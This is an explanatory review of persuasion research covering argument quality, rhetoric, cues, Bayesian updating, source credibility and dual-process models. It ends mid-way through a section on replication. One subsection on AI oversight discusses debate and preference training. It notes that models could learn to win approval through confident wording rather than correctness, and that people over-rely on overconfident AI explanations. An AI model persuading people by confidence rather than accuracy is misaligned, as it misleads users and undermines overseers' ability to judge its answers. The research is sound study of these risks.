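# Argument quality versus rhetoric in persuasion research

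## Argument quality, rhetoric and belief change: the terms of the question

Persuasion research studies how messages change what people believe. One of its oldest questions is whether people change their minds because an argument is good or because the speaker delivers it with confidence, polish or volume. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1950s, and in recent years they have also used language models, AI systems that write text, in place of human speakers.

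In two hypothetical cases, a doctor claims that a new blood-pressure drug is safe. In the first, the doctor speaks haltingly. She says that she is no specialist and might be missing something, but that researchers have run ten careful clinical trials and found no serious side effects. In the second, the doctor says that the drug is safe beyond any doubt because nobody has ever shown that it does harm. He does not mention that nobody has run a trial.

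The two doctors differ in argument quality, which is how much the reasons they offer support the conclusion. They also differ in rhetoric, which covers the features of delivery that can change while the reasons stay the same, such as confidence, length, jargon, order and tone. A course in public speaking could improve the first doctor's delivery without improving her argument. A listener who sides with the second doctor because he sounds so sure is relying on a cue, which is information other than the arguments that people use to decide whether to agree. Confidence is both a cue and part of rhetoric, while a professorship is only a cue.

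Two doctors may both argue that a drug is safe because there is no evidence of harm. Their arguments have nearly the same form, but the conclusion has much more support after fifty trials than after one, and after thorough trials than after sloppy ones. The psychologist Hahn (2020) uses drug safety to make this point in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*. Because quality depends on content, a checklist of fallacies will not measure it.

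### Three separate questions

It is easy to run together three questions about cases like this one:

1. Do strong arguments persuade more than weak ones?
2. Does substance outweigh style, so that good reasons stated badly beat poor reasons stated well?
3. Are the arguments that people find strong the ones with true conclusions?

An experimenter can test whether strong arguments persuade more than weak ones by keeping the delivery the same and changing the reasons. To compare substance with style, the experimenter has to vary both, and the result depends on how much each one varies. If one version of a message cites ten trials and another cites none, but the style changes only from "probably" to "certainly", the design almost guarantees that substance will appear to matter more.

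Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied both content and presentation. They showed 304 people AI answers with little or much detail, in a hesitant, neutral or confident tone. Detailed answers in the neutral tone were associated with the largest belief changes. The study measured detail by counting facts, statistics and citations, so it doesn't show whether better reasons would have changed beliefs more than additional ones. The news site PsyPost (2026) described an experiment in which researchers changed only how a chatbot presented its case, using software to confirm that the facts and claims were identical. Participants moved roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing argument.

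Even if strong arguments persuade more than weak ones, it does not follow that people are good at finding the truth. One reason is the way researchers choose their "strong" arguments. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* points out that they often use pretests and count as strong whatever evokes mainly favourable thoughts. Such experiments measure how strong people judge the reasons to be. If the "strong" version persuades more, the result shows that arguments that appealed to one group also moved a similar group. Hahn objects to inferring real quality from this. She argues that an argument's convincing people does not show that it ought to convince them, just as litter on the street does not show that people ought to litter.

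A second gap, between the quality of an argument and the truth of its conclusion, would remain even if people judged quality perfectly. Ten trials can miss a rare side effect, and a dishonest doctor can invent the trials or conceal an eleventh. Hahn notes that neither logic nor probability theory can show whether an argument's premises are true. An audience that weighs reasons flawlessly can therefore still reach a false conclusion if it cannot check what it hears. However, it seems plausible that good reasons are easier to find for true claims than for false ones. The truth advantage is the extent to which the true side persuades more than the false side when both argue with equal skill. Measuring it requires experiments in which the researchers know the right answer.

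### How far an argument should move a belief

Anyone who says that people respond too much or too little to an argument needs a standard for the right amount. Hahn's standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that governs how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are those a person assigns before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those they assign afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

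Suppose a listener is 55% sure that the drug is safe. Her prior odds are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. She then learns that several early patients developed an irregular heartbeat, a pattern three times as likely if the drug is unsafe as if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so her posterior odds are 1.22 × 1/3, or about 0.41. To convert odds to a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds. This gives 0.41 / 1.41, so the evidence should lower her confidence that the drug is safe from 55% to about 29%.

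The same arithmetic explains the difference between the two doctors. If nobody has tested the drug, a dangerous drug is as likely as a safe one to have no known side effects. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the listener should stay at 55%. After ten good trials, a safe drug is much more likely than a dangerous one to have no known side effects, so she should become more confident.

Hearing the first finding again in longer or grander words should not change the listener's belief, whereas a second, independent finding as damaging as the first would lower it from 29% to about 12%. The size of the shift also depends on her starting point. Someone who began at 90% should fall only to 75% on the news about heartbeats, a drop of 15 points compared with the first listener's 26, although both treat the evidence in the same way. The raw size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to how reasonable it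 was. Its direction is a better guide, since people who agree on the likelihood ratio should all move the same way. Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people do move in the same direction, and by about the same amount.

Hahn defends this standard on the grounds that it serves accuracy. If error is the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, formal results show that a person who wants to minimise it should follow Bayes' rule. The rule does not supply the likelihood ratios, so two listeners who disagree about how common irregular heartbeats are among healthy people can both follow it and still draw different conclusions from the same report.

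### When a cue is evidence

Bayes' rule applies to cues as well as to arguments. If a speaker sounds sure 80% of the time when right and 40% of the time when wrong, a confident tone has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise a listener's belief from 55% to about 71%. Hahn treats authority the same way. An expert's opinion is good evidence when expertise makes the expert more likely to say what is true, but mere power has no such link to the truth.

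People defer to confidence, and this can serve them well. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested the confidence heuristic, in which speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know and listeners who share their interests defer to the more confident speaker. In the first of three experiments, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. One member of each pair usually had a composite picture that closely resembled the suspect, the other had a poor one, and neither could see their partner's. As the heuristic predicts, better evidence made students more confident, and the more confident partner tended to prevail. Students with the better picture typically named an answer first, which may be the signal that persuaded their partners. The effect was larger when the task used geometric shapes, and it was similar face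 to face and by instant message. These tasks suit the heuristic because it is hard to explain why a face looks right. Listeners have less need of it when speakers can give their reasons.

How far a listener should trust a speaker's confidence also depends on whether they share interests. A used-car dealer knows more about the car than the buyer, but the buyer still has good reason to discount the dealer's confidence. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, built this conflict into a similar shape task, in which a player who alone chose the right answer stood to win £60, against £30 each if both chose it. Players with the better evidence gave the right answer aloud 91% of the time but wrote it down privately 97% of the time. Some misled their partners by holding back the answer at the start of the discussion, which hid the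 usual sign of confidence. Players with weak evidence were slightly less accurate in writing (74%) than aloud (77%), so the deception occasionally worked.

A confident tone stops being a useful cue once speakers can produce it at will. If they sound sure 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their tone gives listeners no reason to change their beliefs. Something similar has happened in job applications, where a well-written cover letter used to be a sign of ability. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but that the improvement did not lead to more interviews. It also reports that the letters became less informative.

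Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people could use hedged wording to judge a language model's answers better when the wording tracked accuracy. Participants estimated the probability that an answer was correct after reading the model's explanation, which was written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. They trusted surer and longer explanations more. Yet with long explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability for its answer, people's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better. The models are now old, but the result is about how people read the explanations.

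### How experiments measure belief change

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive a message or to join a control group, which receives nothing or reads about something unrelated. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything from prior beliefs to stubbornness, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the message. Participants often mark their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups. If the average falls from 70 to 58 among people who saw the message, and from 70 to 67 in the control group, the effect is the 12-point fall minus the control group's 3-point fall, or 9 points.

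Some researchers report effects in points and others in standardised units. A standardised effect is the number of points divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. A nine-point shift is 0.3 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 30, and 0.6 if it is 15. Standardised effects allow comparison between studies with different scales, but the same shift looks bigger in a group whose answers are already similar. Points are easier to interpret, though an average shift of nine could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

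Wu and colleagues therefore report both how far a belief moves towards the AI's position and whether the person changes sides. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 changes sides, while someone who moves from 95 to 60 does not, despite moving further. People moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of trials. This fell to 12.2% when measured against what participants thought the AI's position was, so some of the apparent resistance came from misreading it. The experiment had no control group that rated the claims twice without seeing AI answers, so its comparisons between wordings are more reliable than its figures for total belief change.

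To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers survey the same people again days or weeks later. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* cites a case in which a news story favouring the regulation of hog farms raised support by 24.1 percentage points compared with a story against it, and the gap was still 25.2 points three weeks later. In another case, a message about economic benefits raised support for admitting Bulgaria and Romania to the European Union by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but the effect had shrunk to 0.81 points after two weeks.

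### Why this matters for supervising AI

AI systems increasingly do work that people cannot check directly, such as very long proofs or programs, and a supervisor may have little to go on except the system's own explanation. One proposed remedy, debate, has two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and it works only if true answers tend to win. If judges respond to confidence instead, training a system to win their approval will make it more convincing without making it more correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a similar pressure in ordinary training, because developers tune models to people's preferences and people prefer answers that sound certain. Confident wording also seems to make readers less critical. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one AI explanation of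 a moral judgement, either sound or deliberately flawed. When the wording was hedged, 50.4% reported an error, against 40.5% when it was confident, while agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed. These averages appear to pool sound and flawed explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The kind of flaw mattered more than the tone. When an explanation contradicted itself, 69% of readers reported an error, but only 39% did when it left out a necessary step, which is the obvious tactic for an advocate with a weak case.

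## 1951 to 1986: Source credibility and the two routes to persuasion

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Yale psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested how far readers' trust in a source affects what they come to believe. They gave students in a history course four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others read the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The researchers also wrote versions for and against each claim, using essentially the same facts, so that neither source always argued the same side.

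The main analysis covers the 61 students who answered questionnaires five days before the reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss counted how often opinions moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted how often they moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The gap varied by topic. It was 36 points for submarines, but for cinemas the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive.

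Students learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted, answering 82% of factual questions correctly after reading articles from distrusted sources and 84% after reading articles from trusted ones. But trust affected whether they accepted the conclusion and how they rated the reasoning. Among students who had not agreed with an article beforehand, 50% thought its facts justified its conclusion when they trusted the source, compared with 37% when they did not. A cue can therefore change how strong people think an argument is, even when the wording stays the same.

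### The sleeper effect

Four weeks later the trusted sources' advantage had disappeared. Net agreement with them had dropped from 23.0% to 12.3%, while net agreement with the distrusted sources had risen from 6.6% to 14.0%. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. The term came from wartime research on an army propaganda film, which had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days.

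Forgetting the source did not seem to be the whole explanation, because many of the Yale students could still name it after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people stop associating the content with its source. A student asked about submarines remembers the arguments but does not think of *Pravda* unless somebody mentions it, and so may overlook a good reason to discount them.

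The experiment had no group that read nothing, so the rise could also have been ordinary drift in opinion. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, addressed this by pooling 72 data sets in a meta-analysis. They distinguished an absolute sleeper effect, in which people who distrust the source become more persuaded over time and the control group does not, from a relative one, in which persuasion by the distrusted source only declines less than persuasion by the trusted one. On average they found only the relative effect. Persuasion by trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations, while agreement with distrusted sources rose by 0.08, the same amount as among people who had received no message.

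The rise was larger when the arguments and the warning about the source both had a strong initial impact, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned about the source after reading. The arguments have to be good enough to have a lasting effect, and the warning strong enough to suppress that effect at first. Readers who know from the start that a source is unreliable may never take in its arguments. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes a different sleeper effect, in which weak messages from credible sources gain influence over time.

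### Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model

By the 1970s researchers had found that expert speakers sometimes persuaded people more than non-experts, sometimes no more, and sometimes less. Researchers developed two theories to explain when each would happen, both based on how much thought people give a message.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of deciding whether to accept a conclusion. In systematic processing, people try to understand the arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right or that people generally agree with those they like. These rules save effort but lead to more mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to examine the arguments when being right matters to them and to use rules otherwise.

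In Chaiken's first experiment, 183 students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Some students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, while the others expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss it changed their opinions by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale after six arguments and 1.3 after two, and the administrator's likeability made no reliable difference. Among the other students, the likeable administrator changed opinions by 2.6 points and the rude one by 1.2, while the number of arguments made no reliable difference. Chaiken had predicted this pattern, but the contrast between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. A second experiment with 80 students gave clearer support. When the proposal would not affect them for years,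 students were more persuaded by one argument from a likeable speaker than by five from an unpleasant one, but this preference disappeared when the proposal would affect them soon.

However, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) pointed out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* that a reader can notice that there are six arguments without thinking about any of them. The reader can then follow a simple rule, that a position with many reasons behind it is probably right. To show that people weigh reasons, an experimenter has to keep the number of arguments fixed and vary their quality.

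### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo developed their own theory over the same period and set it out in full in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). It concerns attitudes, meaning people's general evaluations of a person, object or issue, and it begins with the assumption that people want their attitudes to be correct. They cannot examine every message they meet, so the amount of elaboration, or thinking about the arguments, varies from none to a great deal. It depends on two things:

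- **Motivation:** people think harder when an issue affects them, when they are personally responsible for the judgement, or when they enjoy thinking.
- **Ability:** people can think harder when they know the subject, can follow the message, hear it more than once and are not distracted.

When motivation and ability to think about a message are both high, people take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They compare each argument with what they already know, and their attitude depends on the thoughts that result. Good arguments produce mostly favourable thoughts and bad ones produce objections, so extra thinking makes good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. When either motivation or ability is low, people take the peripheral route, and any change in attitude comes from a cue such as an attractive speaker. Petty and Cacioppo compare this to a student who has not studied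 for a multiple-choice exam and guesses by thinking, perhaps quite hard, about the position of the answers rather than the subject of the question.

The same feature of a message can serve as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much people think and in which direction. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, recall an earlier study of a shampoo advertisement in which good-looking endorsers were as persuasive to interested readers as to uninterested ones. They had expected looks to matter only to the uninterested. They explained the result by treating an endorser's hair as evidence about the shampoo. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and a theory that allows a feature several roles can explain almost any result unless researchers specify the role in advance.

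Rhetoric can also affect how much people think about a message. Petty and colleagues cite an experiment in which rhetorical questions made people think more about a message when the topic hardly affected them, but disrupted their thinking when the topic was important to them and they were already paying attention.

The theory also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route will last longer, predict behaviour better and resist later counterarguments more. A person who thinks an argument through links the new attitude to many things they already know, which makes it easier to recall and defend. An attitude that rests on a cue has little to support it once the person stops thinking of the cue. Chaiken's first experiment offers some support. About ten days later, students who had expected to discuss the proposal had kept their new opinions. Among the others, the effect of the likeable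 administrator had shrunk from 2.6 points to 1.7.

### Where the two models differ

The theories make many of the same predictions, but they differ on whether people can use cues and examine arguments at the same time. In the heuristic-systematic model they can, so a reader may find an article's reasoning sound and still rate it lower because of who wrote it. But in the 1986 version of the elaboration likelihood model, cues become less important as people examine arguments more closely. Kumkale and Albarracín note that Petty and his colleagues later revised this principle to recognise that the two processes can occur together.

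The sleeper effect is a useful test because it requires both the arguments and the warning to affect the same person. The heuristic-systematic model allows for this directly. The effect seems impossible under the original trade-off, and Petty and Cacioppo could account for it only by adding that people must first think carefully about the arguments and then learn about the source. The meta-analysis supports both conditions.

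The models also differ in how they describe low-effort processing. Chaiken's heuristics are rules about whether a message is likely to be right. The peripheral route includes these rules but also processes that involve no rule, such as coming to like a product because its advertisement plays pleasant music. In later versions of Chaiken's model, people think only as much as they need to feel sufficiently confident, so a cue that gives them enough confidence can end their careful thinking about the message.

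### The exam experiment

The 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues varied the quality of the arguments while keeping their number at eight. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its policies, and asked them to rate the sound quality of a recorded statement. The recording argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

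- **Personal relevance:** the change would take effect either next year or in ten years, long after these students had left.
- **Argument strength:** the strong version used statistics and other data, such as a claim that the exam had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.
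- **Source expertise:** the statement came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.

The researchers had chosen the arguments by testing beforehand what thoughts each one prompted, a method that later drew criticism. The table gives the average attitude to the exam in each of the eight groups, in standardised units. A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

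| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 units, while the gap between the Commission and the school class was only about 0.1. Strong arguments from the school class were far more persuasive than weak ones from the Commission. When the exam was ten years away, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3, and the gap between the two sources grew to about 0.7.

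This pattern is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, and it is better evidence for the theory than the size of either effect alone. The experiment cannot show that arguments matter more than expertise in general, because the arguments differed more in quality than the sources did in expertise. On 11-point scales, students rated the strong arguments 8.9 and the weak ones 4.5, but they rated the expert source's qualifications 6.8 and the school class's 5.7. This imbalance does not affect the interaction, because both groups heard the same recordings attributed to the same sources. Only the date differed between the groups, so it must have changed how much students relied on the arguments and on the source. Both interactions were statistically significant, although the one involving expertise only just reached the usual threshold.

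Students recalled no more arguments when the exam was close, and those who recalled more did not agree more, so better memory does not explain the result. This fits the theory's claim that people are persuaded by their own thoughts about the arguments. However, the researchers did not record those thoughts, so the experiment supports the claim only indirectly.

### The razor experiment

Petty and colleagues then tested the same idea on advertising. They divided 160 students into eight groups of 20 and gave each student a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for an invented disposable razor called Edge. To make the razor relevant, they told half the students that it would soon be on sale in their city and that they could choose a razor as a gift. The other half expected to choose a toothpaste and read that only shops on the East Coast would stock the razor.

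The strong advertisement said that the Edge razor had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor and that a special coating prevented nicks. The weak one said that the razor floated in water and that it "can only be used once but will be memorable". The endorsers were either two famous athletes (a golfer and a tennis player) or unknown citizens of Bakersfield, California. After the trouble with shampoo, the researchers had checked that most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to a razor's merits. Students rated the product from −4 to +4.

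| Arguments and endorsers | Razor relevant | Razor not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, celebrities | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Strong, unknown citizens | 1.98 | 0.96 |
| Weak, celebrities | −1.36 | 1.21 |
| Weak, unknown citizens | −1.10 | −0.12 |

Among students who expected to choose a razor, strong arguments raised the rating by about 3.1 points and celebrities made no difference. Among the rest, celebrities raised it by about 1.1 points and strong arguments by about 0.9. The interaction between this expectation and argument strength was much clearer than in the exam study. Even uninterested readers responded somewhat to the arguments, which fits a continuum of thinking better than a switch between two modes.

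Paying attention mainly hurt the weak advertisement. When it featured celebrities, its rating was 1.21 among students with no stake in razors and −1.36 among students with a stake, while the strong advertisement with celebrities scored about the same in both groups. Strong arguments also made students more willing to buy the razor, but celebrities did not. The researchers again lacked direct evidence of elaboration. They asked students to list what they had thought while looking at the advertisement, but only after the students had finished the whole booklet, and the students listed barely one thought each about the product.

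### Creating the conditions for weighing reasons

If these models are right, whether an audience responds to reasons depends on the situation. The students in the exam experiment came from the same course, and a single detail about the date changed what persuaded them. Someone who designs a jury procedure, a public consultation or a product label can make people more responsive to reasons by giving them a stake in the answer or responsibility for it, writing so that they can follow, supplying the background they lack, and removing distractions.

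Motivation and ability may matter less on familiar controversies. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, pooled 54 data sets and found that a source's influence depended on people's motivation and ability only when they had no existing attitude to the issue. People who already have a view can rely on that instead of on the source. Motivation can also bias thinking. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of parents deciding whether their children are delinquents, who have equally strong reasons to think about the evidence and to reach a particular conclusion.

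Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that even unbiased thinking does not guarantee reaching the truth. The Edge razor and its comparison tests were fictitious, yet the students who had the most reason to examine the advertisement responded most to its claims.

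## 1988 to 2017: Disputes over what makes an argument strong

In their pretests for the exam experiment, Petty and Cacioppo counted arguments as strong if students responded to them with mostly favourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) reprints one strong argument, that since Duke University introduced such an exam "the grade point average of undergraduates has increased by 31%", compared with 8% at similar universities without one. One of the weaker arguments was that the exam would put the university "at the forefront of a national trend". Kruglanski and Thompson reused some of the weaker arguments in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999).

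Most people would agree that the argument about Duke is better, but the researchers' definition of "strong" limits what they can conclude. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that strong arguments will persuade careful readers more than weak ones, but by this definition strong arguments are just the ones that careful readers like. The communication researcher O'Keefe objected in 1990 that no result could count against such a prediction, and he compared the finding to a discovery that bachelors are unmarried. If careful readers were unmoved by the strong arguments, the researchers would conclude that the arguments had not been strong or that the readers had not been careful.

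The objection applies to only part of the exam experiment. The finding that students rely less on the arguments when the exam is ten years away was a real discovery, because nothing in the definition guarantees it. But the experiment provides little evidence about sound reasoning, because flattery that prompted favourable thoughts in the pretest would also have counted as a strong argument.

### Desirable consequences and probable ones

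All the arguments for the exam have the same basic form: the exam will have a certain consequence, the consequence is good, so the university should adopt the exam. Such an argument can be strong because the consequence is very desirable or because the evidence makes that consequence very probable. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, pointed out that Petty and Cacioppo's materials mixed these two sources of strength.

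A careful reader should respond to both the desirability of a consequence and its probability. In the theory of attitudes on which Areni and Lutz drew, the two are multiplied to give each consequence's contribution to the reader's attitude. Suppose a student rates the desirability of a higher starting salary at 8 out of 10 and of parental approval at 2. If the exam has a 20% chance of raising salaries and a 90% chance of pleasing parents, the salary contributes 1.6 and parental approval 1.8. Better evidence that raised the probability of a higher salary to 60% would triple the salary's contribution to 4.8.

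When Areni and Lutz asked participants to rate the original arguments, the strong and weak ones differed in how desirable their predicted outcomes were, but not in how probable. The strong arguments promised benefits such as better grades and higher salaries, while one of the weak ones said the exam would make students more anxious. The students in the original experiments may simply have preferred the more attractive promises.

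In the 2002 study, two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, analysed all 18 arguments from the same materials. They answered standard questions from argumentation theory, such as whether anything else could explain the rise in grades. About 90% of their answers about the strong arguments were favourable and 3% unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones. The strong arguments did better on both desirability and probability. This partly answers O'Keefe, since the arguments that students liked were also better by an independent standard. However, it also means that Areni and Lutz's participants missed a real difference in the quality of the evidence.

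To see whether that difference affects persuasion, the researchers wrote new arguments for an oral exam and gave them to 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. Every version promised the same three benefits, and only the support for them changed:

- **Better grades:** both versions cited a 34% rise at a university with the exam, but the weak one added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
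- **Better teaching:** the source was either the education ministry or a teacher at a university that had adopted the exam, who was in effect praising his or her own work.
- **Higher starting salaries:** the examples came either from two universities or from a single hotel and catering school.

The poor evidence was just as persuasive as the good evidence, even among students who expected to take the exam themselves. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The small sample is less able to explain why only two of the 302 thoughts the students listed mentioned any of the flaws.

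Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied desirability and probability separately in one experiment. More desirable consequences made the text more persuasive, but better evidence for them did not. Personal involvement didn't change either result, which is also a problem for the elaboration likelihood model. They suggest that readers find it harder to examine the link between a policy and its consequences than to judge whether the consequences are desirable. A reader can tell at once that a higher salary is good, but to doubt that a policy raised grades, she has to think of what else might have raised them.

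If that is right, the claim that strong arguments persuade is less reassuring than it sounds. A dishonest speaker can promise higher salaries as easily as an honest one. The evidence should distinguish them, but these readers overlooked it.

### Values, outcomes and impressions

The exam and razor experiments made a message matter to people by giving them something to gain or lose. In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) pooled 38 studies and argued that psychologists had been using the word "involvement" for three different things. An issue may touch people's lasting values, as abortion does, or affect an outcome they want, such as graduating. People may also care about the impression they make because they expect to discuss their opinion with others, as in Chaiken's first experiment. The table shows how much more a message persuaded highly involved people than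 less involved people, in standard deviations. A negative number means the message persuaded highly involved people less.

| What was at stake | All studies | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcomes | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression on others | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

People whose values were at stake resisted even strong arguments, though they resisted weak ones more. Only a stake in the outcome made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. The figures for impressions come from just five studies.

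Even the result for outcomes came mainly from one group of researchers. In studies by Petty, Cacioppo and others with ties to Ohio State University, having a stake in the outcome increased persuasion by 0.56 standard deviations when the arguments were strong and reduced it by 0.58 when they were weak. Other researchers found effects of 0.14 for strong arguments and 0.01 for weak ones, neither reliably different from zero. Having a stake therefore widened the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments by about 1.14 standard deviations in the Ohio State studies and by about 0.13 elsewhere.

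Johnson and Eagly looked for the cause but did not find it. They had 182 students rate the arguments, and the contrast between strong and weak arguments was about the same in both sets of studies. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at making the issue matter to people, but 40% of the studies on outcomes had no check on whether it mattered to them. The Ohio State researchers may also have been less willing to publish weak results. Of the 20 studies on outcomes, 11 used the same topic, comprehensive exams, so nobody could be sure the pattern would hold for other topics.

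Petty and Cacioppo argue that the findings on values can be explained without a separate kind of involvement. They say personal interests can become so intense that people stop thinking about a message or think about it only to defend themselves. Johnson and Eagly regard a threat to someone's values as different in kind from a very large stake in an outcome. The studies they pooled cannot show which view is right, because the ones on values mostly used political issues that people already knew well, while the ones on outcomes mostly used unfamiliar university policies.

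*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, reports two experiments in which having a stake in the outcome widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments only among people who knew little about the topic. One experiment relied on people's own reports of their knowledge, and the other varied it directly. The well-known effect of involvement may therefore occur mainly on issues where people have not yet made up their minds.

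### A single route to persuasion

Kruglanski and Thompson questioned the division between cues and arguments. They imagine an environmental expert who says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener accepts the conclusion because she believes that governments should ban anything that damages the ozone layer. Another has no view about the ozone layer but accepts it because he believes that experts are usually right. Petty and Cacioppo would say that the first listener took the central route and the second the peripheral one. Under Kruglanski and Thompson's theory, the unimodel, both listeners did the same thing, because each applied a rule they already believed to a piece of evidence.

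A difference in difficulty may explain why so many experiments had found that interested people rely on arguments and uninterested people on cues. Kruglanski and Thompson examined 13 leading studies from both dual-process traditions and judged that the cue was easier to process than the arguments in every one. The cue was usually a short statement about the speaker, followed by a much longer message. In the exam experiment, Petty and colleagues gave students a brief description of the source and then eight developed arguments. Students with little interest may have used the source because it was short and came first, while those with more interest may have used the arguments because they had the patience to get that far.

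Kruglanski and Thompson tested this with a long cue about the source's expertise. Students read a one-page résumé of a man who supported comprehensive exams, then a letter from him containing six arguments. The résumé described him as either an expert on university curricula or a specialist in physical education for young children. Students then rated the exam from −4 to 4. His expertise made no reliable difference to students whom the exam would not affect. Among those it would affect, the average rating was 0.22 after the expert's letter and −0.95 after the non-expert's. This is the reverse of the usual finding that expertise matters most to people with no stake in the issue.

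In another experiment, some students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. When a description of about 50 words replaced the full-page résumé, the expert's proposal kept its advantage even among these distracted students. With the full-page résumé, the expert's advantage was about 1.9 points among students who could concentrate, but distracted students preferred the non-expert's proposal. The unimodel explains why distraction should shrink the advantage, but it doesn't explain this reversal.

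Kruglanski and Thompson then removed cues. They gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and varied the strength of each set separately. Among students the exam would not affect, strong opening arguments raised the rating by 1.27 points and strong later arguments by only 0.08. Among students it would affect, the increases were 0.20 and 1.61 points. The short opening arguments had the same pattern of effects as cues in the older experiments.

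Kruglanski and Thompson checked the thoughts that students listed afterwards. With the long résumé, expertise had its effect through students' thoughts about the exam in general and through new arguments they came up with themselves, not through their thoughts about the letter's arguments. This counts against a reply that a defender of two routes could make, that the long résumé worked indirectly by making the letter's arguments look better. With the short description, expertise did have its effect through thoughts about the letter's arguments, as the dual-process theories allow.

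These experiments all concerned the same exam, and some of the effects only just reached statistical significance. Still, they expose a flaw in the older comparisons. People who care about an issue may give more weight to whatever takes effort to understand, whether it is an argument or a long list of qualifications. The unimodel does not solve O'Keefe's problem, though, because it helps to explain what persuades people but not whether it should persuade them. It counts anything a person considers relevant as evidence, so a line of scripture may outweigh a flawless argument for a devout reader.

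### The replication dispute

The elaboration likelihood model also predicts that people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, will distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported this effect in 1983. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) tried to repeat it and nine other well-known effects across 20 university participant pools.

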